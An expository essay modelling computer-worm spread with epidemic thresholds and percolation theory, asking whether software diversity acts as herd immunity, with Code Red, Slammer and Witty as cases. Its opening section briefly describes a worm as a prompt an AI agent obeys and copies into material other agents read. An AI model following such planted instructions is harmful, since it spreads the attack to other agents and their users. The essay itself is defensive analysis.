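# Epidemic thresholds and software diversity as herd immunity against worms

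## What a worm needs in order to spread

A computer worm is code that copies itself from machine to machine without a person's help. In *Thresholds for virus spread on networks*, Draief, Ganesh and Massoulié distinguish worms from viruses, which typically need someone to open an attachment or run a program. A worm can also be a text prompt that an AI agent reads, follows as an instruction and copies into material that other agents will read. Below, "host" means one machine or one AI agent.

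Most worms depend on a particular flaw in a particular product, so a host running something else is unharmed. Vaccination stops a disease by making enough people resistant that the infection can no longer keep spreading. Geer (2004), in *Is an Operating System Monoculture a Threat to Security?*, a speech for a debate with Scott Charney of Microsoft, argued that variety in software could stop a worm in the same way. In his account, a monoculture means "going above a critical threshold of common vulnerability", and its machines need not be identical.

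Herd immunity is the medical term for the protection he had in mind. In *Herd Immunity*, Fine, Eames and Heymann found that writers used the term for the share of a population that is immune, for a threshold share at which infection should decline, and for a pattern of immunity that should keep a new infection out. Here it means that enough hosts are resistant for an outbreak to die out even though vulnerable hosts remain.

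A software variant is a version or product different enough from others that an attack on one of them fails against it. The analogy with vaccination is imperfect because a vaccinated person resists the disease, while a variant resists only attacks that exploit flaws it doesn't have. The vulnerable share, v, is the fraction of all hosts on which a given attack works, so every attack has its own v. If hosts are split equally among four variants that share no flaws, an attack on any one variant has a v of 25%.

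### The threshold

Kermack and McKendrick (1927), in *A Contribution to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics*, asked whether an epidemic ends only when nobody is left to infect. Their SIR model divides a population into people not yet infected (susceptible), people who are ill (infected), and people who have recovered or died (removed). They assumed that one infection gives complete immunity. For a worm, Draief and colleagues count a host as removed once someone has patched it, a quarantine has cut it off, or the worm on it has run out of targets.

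Take N hosts, of which vN are vulnerable. Let S be the number of vulnerable hosts not yet infected, I the number infected and C the number cleared. Each infected host makes β contacts a day that would infect a vulnerable host, and defenders clear infected hosts at a rate γ, so that an infection lasts 1/γ days on average. Under random mixing every host is equally likely to contact every other, and a fraction S/N of the contacts therefore lands on a host the worm can still infect:

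dS/dt = −β × I × S/N

dI/dt = β × I × S/N − γ × I

dC/dt = γ × I

If every host were vulnerable and none yet infected, one infected host would infect β others a day for 1/γ days. That average, β/γ, is the basic reproduction number, R0. In the actual population only a fraction v of the contacts finds a vulnerable host, and the average falls to the effective reproduction number, R = v × R0. At the start of an outbreak S is close to vN, and the second equation becomes dI/dt = γ × (R − 1) × I. The number of infected hosts grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if R is below 1. Setting R = 1 gives the epidemic threshold:

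v = 1/R0

Kermack and McKendrick stated the same result in terms of population density. No epidemic can occur unless the density of susceptible people exceeds the removal rate divided by the infection rate. Vaccination planners use the threshold to calculate the share of people who must be resistant, 1 − 1/R0. *Commentary on the use of the reproduction number R* (Vegvari, Abbott and colleagues, 2021) gives this share as 50% for an R0 of 2 and 67% for an R0 of 3. If software hosts divide evenly among k variants with no flaw in common, the vulnerable share v is 1/k, and diversity stops a worm that exploits a single flaw when k is larger than R0.

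R0 depends on more than the worm itself. *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms*, by Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi, calculates it for worms that try Internet addresses at random. In that case, R0 is the number of addresses an infected machine tries before someone removes it, multiplied by the fraction of addresses that belong to vulnerable machines. Code Red, an Internet worm of 2001, could infect about 360,000 machines among some 4.3 billion addresses, or fewer than one in ten thousand. It was certain to die out only if R0 was at most one, which meant that each infected machine could try no more than 11,930 addresses. At six tries a second, the rate used in the paper's simulation, a machine reaches that limit in about 33 minutes. A worm can therefore spread even when very few addresses are vulnerable, if infected machines stay online for hours.

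### How far an outbreak runs

Above the threshold an outbreak still ends before it has infected everything. I rises as long as S is larger than N/R0. Once S has fallen to that level, an infected host is more likely to be cleared than to infect another, and the outbreak wanes. Dividing the first equation by the third gives dS/dC = −R0 × S/N. Integrating this over the whole outbreak, with z for the fraction of vulnerable hosts that ever become infected, yields the final-size equation:

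z = 1 − exp(−R × z)

Kermack and McKendrick derived an equivalent equation for diseases whose infectivity and removal rate change during the illness. Under their assumptions, z depends only on R and never reaches 1.

Suppose a worm has an R0 of 4, so the threshold is a vulnerable share of 25%. If the attack works on half of all hosts, R is 2 and the equation gives a z of about 0.80, so the worm infects about 80% of the vulnerable hosts, or 40% of all hosts. If it works on 30% of hosts, R is 1.2 and z is about 0.31, so the worm infects about 9% of all hosts. Kermack and McKendrick's rule of thumb is that when the vulnerable share is just above the threshold, the epidemic infects about twice the excess over the threshold. At a vulnerable share of 30%, the excess is five percentage points and the rule predicts 10%, close to the exact figure.

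They also concluded that a population exactly at its threshold has no epidemic, but a slight rise in infectivity can cause a large one. If v is 25% and a faster version of the worm raises R0 from 4 to 5, R rises from 1 to 1.25 and the worm infects 37% of the vulnerable hosts.

The SIR model suits a machine that somebody patches. A machine that somebody merely wipes and restores, with the flaw still in place, can catch the worm again, and for that case modellers use the SIS model, in which a cleared host goes back to being susceptible. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Epidemic Dynamics in Networks*, model computers this way. Write i for the infected fraction of all hosts:

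di/dt = β × i × (v − i) − γ × i

The threshold is again v = 1/R0. Above it, the infection persists at the level where new infections balance clearances, which is i = v − 1/R0, or 1 − 1/R as a share of the vulnerable hosts. With an R0 of 4 and half of all hosts vulnerable, a quarter of all hosts are infected at any moment for as long as the flaw remains. This is lower than the SIR model's 40% only because it counts the hosts infected at one time, while the SIR figure counts every host ever infected.

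### Extinction by chance

These equations describe average behavior, but an outbreak that starts from one host can differ from the average. Defenders may clear the first infected host, the seed, before it infects any others. Sellke and colleagues therefore model the early phase as a branching process, in which each infected host independently infects a random number of others.

Let p be the probability that the line of infections from one seed dies out. If the seed infects k hosts, its line dies out only if all k of their lines do, which has probability p to the power k. Averaging over k gives the equation that *Epidemiological Dynamics in Populations Structured by Neighbourhoods and Households* writes as G(p) = p, and p is its smallest non-negative solution. With a constant clearing rate, p = 1/R whenever R exceeds 1. The chance of a major epidemic is then 1 − 1/R, which *Will an outbreak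 exceed available resources for control?* describes as the standard estimate. At R = 2, half of the lines started by a single seed die out, and at R = 1.2, five in six do.

The exact chance of a large outbreak from one seed depends on how much hosts vary. If every infection lasts equally long, as in the model of Draief and colleagues, it equals the final size z, which is 80% at R = 2. Early extinction is more common when a few hosts cause most of the infections. *Scenario analysis for potential community spread of Andes virus (ANDV)* reports that over 70% of simulated outbreaks from one case died out at an R0 of 2.12, whereas 1/R0 would give 47%.

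An attacker can make a worm less likely to die out by chance by starting it in many places, because every seed's line has to die out separately. At R = 1.2, the probability that all the seeds fail is about 16% with ten seeds and about one in 80 million with a hundred. Geer pointed out that the Witty worm of 2004 appeared at more than a hundred points at once.

A worm with R below 1 can still infect some hosts before it dies out. At R = 0.8, one seed results in an average of 1/(1 − R) = 5 infected hosts, including itself. For ten seeds of Code Red with R held at 0.83, Sellke and colleagues calculated a mean of 58 infected hosts and a 99% probability of fewer than 360, out of 360,000 vulnerable ones. The outbreak stays small, and its size no longer grows with the population.

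### Stopping, shrinking and slowing

Software diversity might stop an outbreak, shrink it or slow it, and arguments for diversity often fail to distinguish these effects. The table continues the example with an R0 of 4. Both infected shares are percentages of all hosts, the chance is 1 − 1/R, and the last column compares early growth rates, which are γ × (R − 1).

| Vulnerable share | R | Ever infected (SIR) | Infected at any time (SIS) | Chance that one seed takes off | Early growth rate, relative to the first row |
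|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 98% | 75% | 75% | 1 |
| 50% | 2 | 40% | 25% | 50% | 1/3 |
| 30% | 1.2 | 9% | 5% | 17% | 1/15 |
| 25% | 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Only the last row is herd immunity. Much of the case for diversity is about shrinking the pool of vulnerable hosts. *Risks of Monoculture*, in Communications of the ACM, notes that Blaster infected more than 1.4 million Windows systems in under a month in 2003, and that it would have had fewer systems to infect if the operating system market had been more varied. That is very likely true, and it would be true even if the worm reached every vulnerable host. With an R0 of 100, cutting the vulnerable share v from 50% to 10% leaves R at 10, and the worm still infects practically all the vulnerable hosts. The damage falls by four fifths because there are fewer vulnerable hosts, but their resistant neighbours don't protect those that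 remain. For that, v would have to fall below 1%.

Slowing a worm helps only if someone uses the extra time to protect hosts. Geer cited a finding by Qualys, a company that scans networks for flaws, that patching has a half-life, a fixed interval in which owners patch half of the systems still unpatched. In the example, one half-life reduces v from 50% to the threshold of 25%. How many hosts this saves depends on how far the worm has spread by then, and a worm growing at a third of the speed will have spread much less.

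### The assumptions behind v = 1/R0

Kermack and McKendrick tested their equations against deaths from plague in Bombay in 1905 and 1906. They listed their assumptions, including uniform susceptibility, an equal chance of infection for every rat and constant rates, and conceded that none of them strictly held. The curve still fitted roughly, so a rough fit is weak evidence for the assumptions. Four of them are doubtful for software, and researchers later relaxed each one.

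Fox, Elveback and colleagues (1971) examined why epidemics still occurred where a large proportion of people were immune, and argued that the usual concept of herd immunity applies directly only to randomly mixing populations. A worm that picks addresses at random comes close to random mixing, but one that travels through address books or messages between agents follows a contact network, where a few hubs may have most of the links.

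The formula also treats all hosts as alike. Xu and colleagues note that many models of computer viruses borrowed from biology the assumption that all nodes are equally able to infect others. *Estimation of reproduction numbers in real time* states that R0 does not determine the final size of an outbreak when there are several types of host, although it still gives the share of hosts that must be resistant if resistance is distributed at random. Where people mix in households, 1 − 1/R0 is only a lower bound on that share. Offices whose machines contact one another repeatedly could raise the required share in the same way.

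The formula also assumes that an attack either always works on a given host or never does. If an attack succeeds on only some attempts, hosts are partly resistant, and a single number v does not describe them.

The last assumption is that the attack stays fixed, and here the comparison with vaccination is weakest. If two variants each run on 20% of hosts and R0 is 4, a worm written for either one has an R of 0.8 and dies out. A worm that carries both attacks has a v of 40% and an R of 1.6, and it infects about 64% of the hosts running either variant, or about a quarter of all hosts. Geer remarked that malicious programs had used several ways in since the 2001 worm Nimda, and that the back doors they left made the surviving machines more alike. By his account, Charney's main objection was that a virus writer has intentions and a mutating microbe has none. Geer replied that intention merely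 speeds up selection. Even if he was right, v is no longer constant, because each attack the writer adds to the worm raises it.

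## 1991 to 2002: contact networks and the vanishing threshold

Random mixing is a poor description of how personal-computer viruses spread around 1990. They travelled mostly on floppy disks, which people swapped mostly with a few colleagues and friends. In 1991 Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White, of IBM's High Integrity Computing Laboratory, modelled the spread of computer viruses on a contact network. *Analyzing and Modeling Real-World Phenomena with Complex Networks* (2007), a survey of network research, describes their model as an extension of epidemiology to a directed random graph. Each node is a computer, and a link from A to B means that A can infect B. The links have a direction because someone who gives out software may not receive any in return. In a random graph, chance alone decides which pairs have a link, so most nodes have roughly the same number of links.

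*Computer Viruses* (White, Kephart and Chess, 1995) summarises the assumptions of this work. A computer is either infected or not. Each day an infected computer has some probability of passing the virus on (the birth rate) and some probability that its owner finds and removes it (the death rate). A cleaned computer can be reinfected, so this is an SIS model, and R is the birth rate divided by the death rate. In a simulation of 100 machines with a birth rate five times the death rate, the number of infected machines rose and then levelled off. The SIS formula gives that level as 1 − 1/5 of the machines, or 80. With a birth rate 10% below the death rate, the virus reached a few machines and disappeared.

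IBM's laboratory had recorded virus incidents among several hundred thousand PCs for six years. Thousands of DOS viruses existed by 1995, but fewer than 10% had turned up in a real incident, and ten viruses caused over two thirds of a year's incidents. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993), Kephart and White's follow-up to their first model, attributes this pattern partly to viruses that were below the epidemic threshold. It also explains why the successful viruses spread more slowly than an exponential curve. If people exchange software locally, most of an infected machine's contacts soon have the virus already. White and colleagues found that growth could then be close to linear.

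A virus can be above the threshold in the world but below it inside a company. Kephart and White's *How Prevalent are Computer Viruses?* defines an incident as one entry of a virus into an organisation, together with all the infections that follow there. The average incident involved 3.4 PCs while the companies in the sample were introducing anti-virus measures, and 1.6 PCs in 1991, once the measures had been in place for some time. If each incident started with one infected PC, the average outbreak size is 1/(1 − R), so R was about 0.7 in the earlier period and 0.4 in 1991. The true values were probably somewhat higher, because the averages include incidents in which someone detected the virus before it infected any PC. Meanwhile, several common viruses were stable or increasing in the outside world. Incidents varied widely in size. In the earlier period, only 12% involved more than five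 PCs, but these accounted for 59% of the infected machines.

The Brain virus, first seen in 1987, is one of IBM's cases and bears directly on diversity. It infected the start-up sector of diskettes but not of hard disks, so it spread well while people started their PCs from diskettes. Once most PCs had hard disks, few people started a machine from a diskette and then used other diskettes, and Brain became rare. White and colleagues had only anecdotes and informal counts as evidence of this decline. They concluded more broadly that changes in machines and operating systems did more than anti-virus software to determine which viruses became common worldwide.

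### Counting onward links

In a random graph, no host is very different from the average. For networks with hubs, physicists turned to percolation, the study of when a network that has lost nodes or links at random still has a giant component. A giant component is a single connected piece that contains a sizeable fraction of all the nodes.

Newman's 2002 paper *The spread of epidemic disease on networks* mapped SIR outbreaks onto percolation. Let T be the chance that an infected host passes the worm along a given link before someone removes the worm from that host. If a link transmits at rate r and the infection lasts a time τ, then T = 1 − exp(−r × τ). We can decide in advance whether each link would transmit by tossing a coin that lands heads with probability T, then delete the links that wouldn't. The worm infects exactly those hosts that the remaining links connect, directly or through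 other hosts, to the first infected host. A large outbreak is possible only if the remaining links form a giant component.

Software diversity also deletes nodes, because a worm can neither infect a resistant host nor pass through it. Newman notes that vaccination turns the problem into one of deleting both nodes and links. Counting links gives the threshold for this combined problem.

Write k for a host's degree, p(k) for the fraction of hosts with degree k, E[k] for the average degree and E[k²] for the average of the squared degree. Follow a randomly chosen link to the host at its end. A host with ten links is ten times as likely to be there as a host with one, so the host has degree k with probability k × p(k) / E[k]. The worm arrived along one of its links, which leaves k − 1 onward links. Their average number is

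Σ (k − 1) × k × p(k) / E[k] = (E[k²] − E[k]) / E[k]

Each onward link leads to a vulnerable host with probability v and transmits with probability T. The number of new infections per infected host is therefore

R = v × T × (E[k²] − E[k]) / E[k]

and a large outbreak needs R above 1:

v × T > E[k] / (E[k²] − E[k])

When v = 1, this is Newman's critical value of T. The rule v = 1/R0 still holds if R0 is the number of infections caused by a host that itself caught the worm over a link. Using a randomly chosen host would underestimate R0, because worms spreading over links reach hubs more often than random selection does.

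The average number of onward links also equals E[k] − 1 plus the variance of the degree divided by E[k], so for a given average degree, unequal degrees raise R0. Suppose nine hosts in ten have two links and the tenth has 20. The average degree is 3.8, but 53% of links lead to a host with 20 links, and a host reached along a link has 10.5 onward links on average. If every link transmits, the critical vulnerable share is 9.5%. It would be 33% if every host had four links.

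Newman checked the theory on simulated networks of 100,000 hosts whose numbers of links followed a power law. In one set, the number of hosts with k links fell in proportion to k⁻², and hosts with many more than ten links were very rare. The formula predicted a critical T of 0.329, and the simulations gave 0.32. Random mixing with the same average number of infections per host predicted 0.558. Someone relying on random mixing would therefore have considered a network safe with 50% of hosts vulnerable and every link transmitting, although that was well above the real threshold.

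The match with percolation is less exact than Newman claimed, according to *Second look at the spread of epidemics on networks*. A host that stays infected for longer is more likely to transmit along every one of its links, so transmissions along those links aren't independent. The corrected model has the same threshold, so the criterion for v × T still holds, and a large outbreak reaches the same final size. Two other assumptions matter more for software. The derivation assumes that the network is random apart from its degrees, with few short loops, and that resistant hosts are scattered at random. An office violates both if colleagues all exchange files with one another and all run the same product.

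### The threshold that goes to zero

The degrees of a scale-free network follow a power law, with p(k) proportional to k^(−α). If α is 3 or less, E[k²] grows without limit as the network grows and acquires larger hubs. If α is also above 2, the average degree stays finite, and the right-hand side of the criterion shrinks towards zero.

In 2001 Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, reached this conclusion for the SIS model. They used a mean-field approximation, which treats all hosts of the same degree as alike and ignores exactly who is linked to whom. Let λ be the rate at which a link transmits divided by the rate at which defenders clear a host, and let Θ be the probability that a randomly chosen link leads to an infected host. When infections and clearances balance, a host of degree k is infected with probability

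ρ(k) = λ × k × Θ / (1 + λ × k × Θ)

When infection is rare, ρ(k) is close to λ × k × Θ. Averaging this over the hosts at the ends of links, with the same weights k × p(k) / E[k] as before, gives Θ = λ × Θ × E[k²] / E[k]. The infection can therefore sustain itself only if

λ > E[k] / E[k²]

If only a share v of hosts is vulnerable, v × λ replaces λ. The −E[k] term is absent because in the SIS model a host can reinfect the neighbour that infected it. Researchers later corrected this estimate of the threshold, but for exponents of 3 or less the estimate goes to zero as the network grows. In that case, no fixed amount of randomly placed diversity would be enough to prevent an epidemic.

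Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani wanted to explain data on real viruses. They used the trade journal Virus Bulletin's monthly prevalence reports from February 1996 to March 2000 to calculate how long 814 viruses survived. Many disappeared within two months. After that, the number of survivors fell exponentially, with a characteristic lifetime of about 14 months for viruses in disk start-up sectors and document macros, and six to nine months for those in program files. Anti-virus software against a new virus was usually on sale within days or weeks, yet the viruses lingered for months or years while infecting only a tiny fraction of computers. In a model with an ordinary threshold, a virus can persist at such low levels only if its spreading rate is barely above the threshold, and it was implausible that this was true of every virus.

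The puzzle disappears if there is no threshold. The two physicists simulated networks of up to 8.5 million nodes with an exponent of 3 and an average of six links per node. Infection persisted at low spreading rates (λ), at a level they calculated to be roughly 2 × exp(−1/(3λ)) of all hosts. This gives 7% for a λ of 0.1 and 0.25% for a λ of 0.05. If every host had exactly six links, the mean-field threshold would be 1/6 and infections at both rates would die out. At a λ of 0.02, however, the formula, which assumes an infinite network, gives only about one infected host in the largest network they simulated, and an infection that small will not last.

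The survival data are weak evidence that the contact network was scale-free. An exponential tail appears whenever a virus has a constant chance per month of disappearing, and many models have that property. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani also assumed that e-mail contacts have essentially the same topology as the physical Internet, although anyone can write to any address regardless of how the cables run. They extended the argument to viruses on floppy disks because all types of virus had similar survival curves. Kephart and White's account, in which people exchange software locally, also produces slow growth, without hubs.

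A. L. Lloyd, who had studied the same problem with R. M. May, objected to the model itself, telling eWeek that it allowed a cleaned machine to catch the virus again and go on spreading it. The objection is fair for viruses that owners remove for good, but the threshold also vanishes without reinfection. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani report in *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks* that other researchers confirmed this for the SIR model, and it also follows from Newman's criterion. Reinfection does affect how long an infection lasts, since an SIR worm eventually runs out of hubs to infect.

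### How much depends on the largest hub

In *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns* (2000), Cohen, Erez and colleagues asked how many of the Internet's nodes could fail at random before the rest lost contact with one another. They showed that the network breaks into disconnected pieces when the surviving fraction drops to 1/(E[k²]/E[k] − 1). This is the threshold for v when T = 1, with failed nodes in place of resistant hosts. For a network of more than a million nodes with an exponent of 2.5, which they took to be roughly the Internet's, they estimated that over 99% of the nodes would have to fail. The resilience that keeps messages getting through also helps a worm spread, so randomly distributed resistance would stop a worm on such a network only if over 99% of hosts were resistant.

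Their figure assumes very large hubs. The table below shows the threshold for networks with an exponent of 2.5, a minimum degree of 1 and links that always transmit, calculated by summing over all degrees up to the largest. The last column gives the number of equally common variants, with no shared flaws, that would stop a worm that exploits one flaw.

| Network | Average onward links | Critical vulnerable share | Variants needed |
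|---|---|---|---|
| Random graph, average degree 1.9 | 1.9 | 53% | 2 |
| Scale-free, largest degree 100 | 6.7 | 15% | 7 |
| Scale-free, largest degree 1,000 | 23 | 4.3% | 24 |
| Scale-free, largest degree 10,000 | 76 | 1.3% | 76 |

The average degree hardly changes between the scale-free rows, from 1.8 in the first to 1.9 in the others. Nearly all the difference in tolerance comes from a few hosts with many links. In the network with a largest degree of 1,000, only about one host in 2,100 has more than 100 links, but a network without such hosts can tolerate a vulnerable share more than three times as large.

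For an exponent of 2.5, Cohen and colleagues estimate the largest degree as the number of hosts to the power 2/3, which gives 100 for a thousand hosts and 10,000 for a million. They replaced the sums with integrals, which makes the thresholds somewhat too low. For a million hosts, they get 1.0% instead of 1.3%. The trend they found is still correct, because the critical share falls roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the largest degree and reaches zero only if the largest degree is infinite.

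Every real network has a largest hub, so the threshold vanishes completely only in the limit where hubs can be arbitrarily large. In *Epidemic dynamics and endemic states in complex networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani recovered an ordinary threshold for networks where very high degrees are exponentially rare. In Newman's example, with a power-law exponent of 3, a cutoff at around 100 contacts changes the behavior of only 1.3% of the population but raises the critical transmissibility T from zero to 0.52. He concluded that health campaigns might do better to concentrate on the most active people. Later researchers studied how well protecting hubs works against worms.

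The critical share also rises when links don't always transmit. If T is 0.1, the critical share is ten times the figure in the table, or 13% for a largest degree of 10,000 and 43% for 1,000. At the same T, a largest degree of 100 gives an R of 0.67 even if every host is vulnerable, so no diversity is needed.

A worm that crosses the threshold also infects fewer hosts on these networks than under random mixing. On the scale-free network with a largest degree of 1,000, R is 2.3 when 10% of hosts are vulnerable. A worm with that R would infect 87% of the vulnerable hosts under random mixing, but percolation theory gives 1.8% on this network, or fewer than two in every thousand hosts overall. Most hosts have only one or two links, nearly all of which lead to resistant neighbours, so the worm circulates among the hubs and seldom reaches other hosts. Diversity fails to provide herd immunity in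 this case, but it still keeps the outbreak very small.

### Which contact networks have hubs

Whether these results apply to a worm depends on how it finds its next host. In 2004, Balthrop, Forrest, Newman and Williamson noted that worms spreading through e-mail address books may have a scale-free contact network, while worms that scan addresses do not.

Address scanning is close to random mixing. Every host is in effect linked to every other host, so all degrees are equal and hubs add nothing to R0. The simple threshold therefore fits the scanning worms of 2001 to 2004 better than the scale-free one. Cohen and colleagues studied the topology of the Internet's communication nodes. A scanning worm's messages pass through those nodes without infecting them, and the number of cables at each node doesn't affect which computers the worm infects.

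A virus that mails itself to everyone in an address book does follow a contact network, but the links run one way. *The structure and function of complex networks* points out that computer viruses normally spread over directed networks, unlike most human diseases. Counting onward links again shows why the direction matters. A virus reaches a host in proportion to the number of address books that list it, and it leaves through the addresses in that host's own book. Write a for the number of books that list a host and b for the number of addresses in its own. Then

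R = v × T × E[a × b] / E[b]

If a and b are independent, E[a × b] / E[b] equals the average size of an address book, and hubs do not affect the threshold. Hubs lower it only if people who appear in many address books also keep large ones. A busy administrator probably does, but a help-desk address that appears in thousands of books and stores no contacts cannot pass the virus on.

A hub must also use its links to spread a worm widely. Newman worked out an extreme case in which the transmissibility T falls in inverse proportion to a host's degree. A host with many contacts then transmits no more often in total than a host with one, so no large outbreak can occur, whatever the distribution of degrees. Mail systems that limit how many messages an account can send per hour similarly lower T for accounts with the largest address books, which affect the threshold most.

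## 2001 to 2004: Code Red, Slammer and Witty

Code Red (July 2001), Slammer (January 2003) and Witty (March 2004) all spread by random scanning, in which an infected machine picked Internet addresses at random and attacked whatever it found there. Limits on outgoing mail did nothing against these worms because they did not spread by email. Each exploited a single flaw: Code Red in Microsoft's web server IIS, Slammer in Microsoft's database SQL Server, and Witty in the firewalls of a much smaller company, Internet Security Systems (ISS).

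Random scanning is also easy to measure. In *The Spread of the Witty Worm*, Shannon and Moore (2004) describe a block of almost entirely unused addresses at the University of California, San Diego, containing about 1/256 of all Internet addresses. A monitor on the block receives roughly one in every 256 packets that a random scanner sends, and hardly any legitimate traffic.

### The growth formula

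IPv4, the addressing system these worms used, has 2^32 addresses, or about 4.3 billion. Let V be the number of vulnerable hosts that the worm can reach, which is v × N in the notation of the SIR model, and let s be the number of addresses an infected host tries per second. Each try finds a vulnerable host with probability V / 2^32. At the start, when almost none of these hosts has the worm yet, one infected host therefore infects

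K = s × V / 2^32

others per second. Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003), in *Internet Quarantine*, give this formula. Once a fraction a of the vulnerable hosts is infected, only a fraction 1 − a of the hits produces a new infection:

da/dt = K × a × (1 − a)

Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, derived this equation for Code Red. Its solution is an S-shaped curve, which rises exponentially at rate K and flattens as the worm runs out of targets. The equation leaves out clearing. For infections that last D seconds on average, the formula of Sellke and colleagues becomes

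R = K × D = s × V × D / 2^32

and setting R = 1 gives the critical number of vulnerable hosts, 2^32 / (s × D).

The shape of the network does not affect how a scanning worm spreads, except that firewalls hide some hosts from outside traffic. The formulas also describe averages, and individual outbreaks vary. *Internet Quarantine* reports 100 simulated outbreaks of a worm like Code Red. After four hours, the worm had infected 55% of the vulnerable hosts on average, and at most 80% in 95 of the runs.

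The growth rate depends only on the product of the scan rate s and the number of vulnerable hosts V. If diversity halves V, a worm that scans twice as fast spreads at the original rate.

### Code Red and a test with fewer vulnerable hosts

The first version of Code Red spread slowly because of a programming error. Every copy started its random number generator from the same value, so newly infected machines tried addresses that other copies had already tried. A corrected version appeared on 19 July 2001. *Code-Red* (Moore, Shannon and Brown, 2002) counted 359,104 infected hosts in less than 14 hours, with a peak of more than 2,000 new infections a minute. Moore and colleagues fitted a growth rate K of 1.6 an hour to their data, while Staniford and colleagues got 1.8 from attacks recorded at another site.

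With 359,000 vulnerable hosts, a K of 1.8 an hour implies six tries a second. Moore, Shannon and Brown observed about 11 probes a second, which would give a K of 3.3, but many of those were probably repeats, because a computer normally resends a connection request that gets no answer. *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis* (Zou, Gong and Towsley, 2002) reports that the worm ran 99 scanning threads and that a connection request timed out after 21 seconds. If no address answered, the threads would try 99/21 = 4.7 new addresses a second, and somewhat more if some answered quickly, so six distinct addresses a second is plausible.

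The worm stopped spreading at midnight UTC, as programmed, and resumed on 1 August. This second outbreak is the nearest thing to an experiment on reducing V, because the code was the same but many owners had patched their machines. Staniford and colleagues found that K had dropped to about 0.7 an hour and inferred that the number of vulnerable hosts was slightly less than 40% of July's.

The reduction looks smaller in the patching data. Moore, Shannon and Brown tested random samples of the hosts infected in July and found that only 32% had the patch before the worm returned. If the other 68% were all still exposed, K would have been 1.2. Something else probably slowed the worm too, such as the blocks some Internet providers placed on web traffic. Even so, the worm came close to saturation within a day, and the monitors counted about 275,000 infected addresses by midnight. Some machines were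 counted more than once because providers reassign addresses. Removing somewhere between a third and three fifths of the vulnerable hosts delayed the worm but did not stop it.

### Slammer and the critical number

Code Red had to wait for a reply before it could attack a machine. Slammer fitted into one 404-byte packet and needed no reply, so an infected host could send copies as fast as its connection allowed. In *Inside the Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) estimated that each host made an average of about 4,000 infection attempts a second in the early phase, and they observed one host making 26,000. Slammer infected at least 75,000 hosts in total and reached more than 90% of vulnerable hosts within ten minutes.

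*The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that each host infected by Slammer initially infected seven others per minute, which implies a doubling time of about six seconds. The paper instead gives 8.5 seconds, which has become the usual figure. That is roughly the average time an infected host takes to infect one other (60/7 = 8.6 seconds). Under exponential growth, the number of infected hosts multiplies by about 2.7 in that time, and the doubling time is ln 2 / K, where K is the growth rate. The paper's 37-minute doubling time for Code Red has the same problem. At a K of 1.6 per hour, the doubling time is 26 minutes.

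The inputs for Slammer are also inconsistent. With 4,000 scans a second from each infected host and 75,000 vulnerable hosts, the formula gives a K of 4.2 a minute and a doubling time of ten seconds. A K of seven would require about 125,000 vulnerable hosts at the same scanning rate. That is possible, because the monitors missed some infected machines due to flaws in Slammer's random number generator, so the count of 75,000 is a lower bound. The calculations below use the lower K, which favours the defenders.

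The table assumes that each infection lasts one day. This is reasonable for Code Red, which existed only in memory and disappeared when someone restarted the machine. The number of infected machines rose and fell with the working day, and Moore and colleagues suspected that many were office computers whose users did not know they were running a web server. A restarted machine could catch the worm again, so the SIS model applies until somebody installs the patch.

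| Worm | Vulnerable hosts (V) | Tries per second (s) | Critical V, one-day infections | R, one-day infections | R, one-hour infections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red | 359,000 | 6 | 8,300 | 43 | 1.8 |
| Slammer | 75,000 | 4,000 | 12 | 6,000 | 250 |
| Witty | 12,000 | 357 | 140 | 86 | 3.6 |

At 11 tries a second, Code Red's critical number would be 4,500.

To prevent an epidemic, the number of equally common variants has to exceed R. That would have meant more than 43 variants of the web server software vulnerable to Code Red, and about 6,000 variants with 12 installations each for Slammer. Two variants instead of one would have halved the number of victims, but R would still have been about 21 for Code Red and 3,000 for Slammer, so practically every host running the targeted variant would have been infected.

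*Internet Quarantine* argues that most threshold assumptions in earlier research no longer held, because worms had become much faster than earlier viruses while treatment had not sped up. The threshold condition itself still holds, but a higher s with an unchanged D moves the critical number far below the number of installations of any popular product.

### Witty and the protection of a small market share

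According to *Inside the Slammer Worm*, attackers before Slammer did not consider products with 20,000 or fewer installations on the Internet promising targets for a scanning worm, but a worm as fast as Slammer could infect 20,000 hosts in under an hour. By the growth formula, it would infect 95% of them in about 12 minutes.

Witty confirmed the warning the following year. Only about 12,000 hosts were vulnerable, or one in 358,000 internet addresses, and Shannon and Moore found that the worm had infected most of them after 45 minutes. The San Diego Supercomputer Center (SDSC, 2004) reported that nearly all computers running the ISS software were compromised. Their owners had been more careful than most in installing a firewall, but ISS had announced the flaw and released a fix only the day before the worm appeared.

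The growth formula reproduces this speed. The monitors detected 160 infected hosts within 30 seconds. Shannon and Moore attribute this to a prepared list of targets or to machines the attacker already controlled, but Errata Security (2014) disputes that the worm needed a list. At the peak of the outbreak, infected hosts sent an average of 970 packets a second. At that rate, K is 9.8 an hour, and the worm takes 45 minutes to spread from 160 hosts to 95% of the 12,000. The table uses the lower average of 357 packets a second, so it probably understates R.

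Witty also damaged the machines it infected, overwriting a random part of the hard disk after every 20,000 packets. Half of the infected machines were inactive after 12 hours. If machines dropped out at a constant rate, the average infection lasted about 17 hours, and R was still about 60.

The number of machines Witty infected is uncertain. In *Witty once more*, a post on the security company F-Secure's blog, Mikko (2004) considered 12,000 too low, because some machines crashed before they could send much traffic and firewalls may have blocked traffic from others. A higher number would make Witty a weaker example of a worm that attacked a rare product, though ISS's products would still have been far less common than Microsoft's.

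A small market share would have been much better protection against a slower worm. If Witty had tried six addresses a second, as Code Red did, and each infection had lasted a day, R would have been 1.4 and the number of infected hosts would have doubled in a day and a half. Users of uncommon software who felt safe in 2001 were roughly right about the scanning worms of the time. By 2004, a worm could infect nearly all the vulnerable machines even when there were few of them, although their small number still limited the total infected.

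### What slower growth is worth

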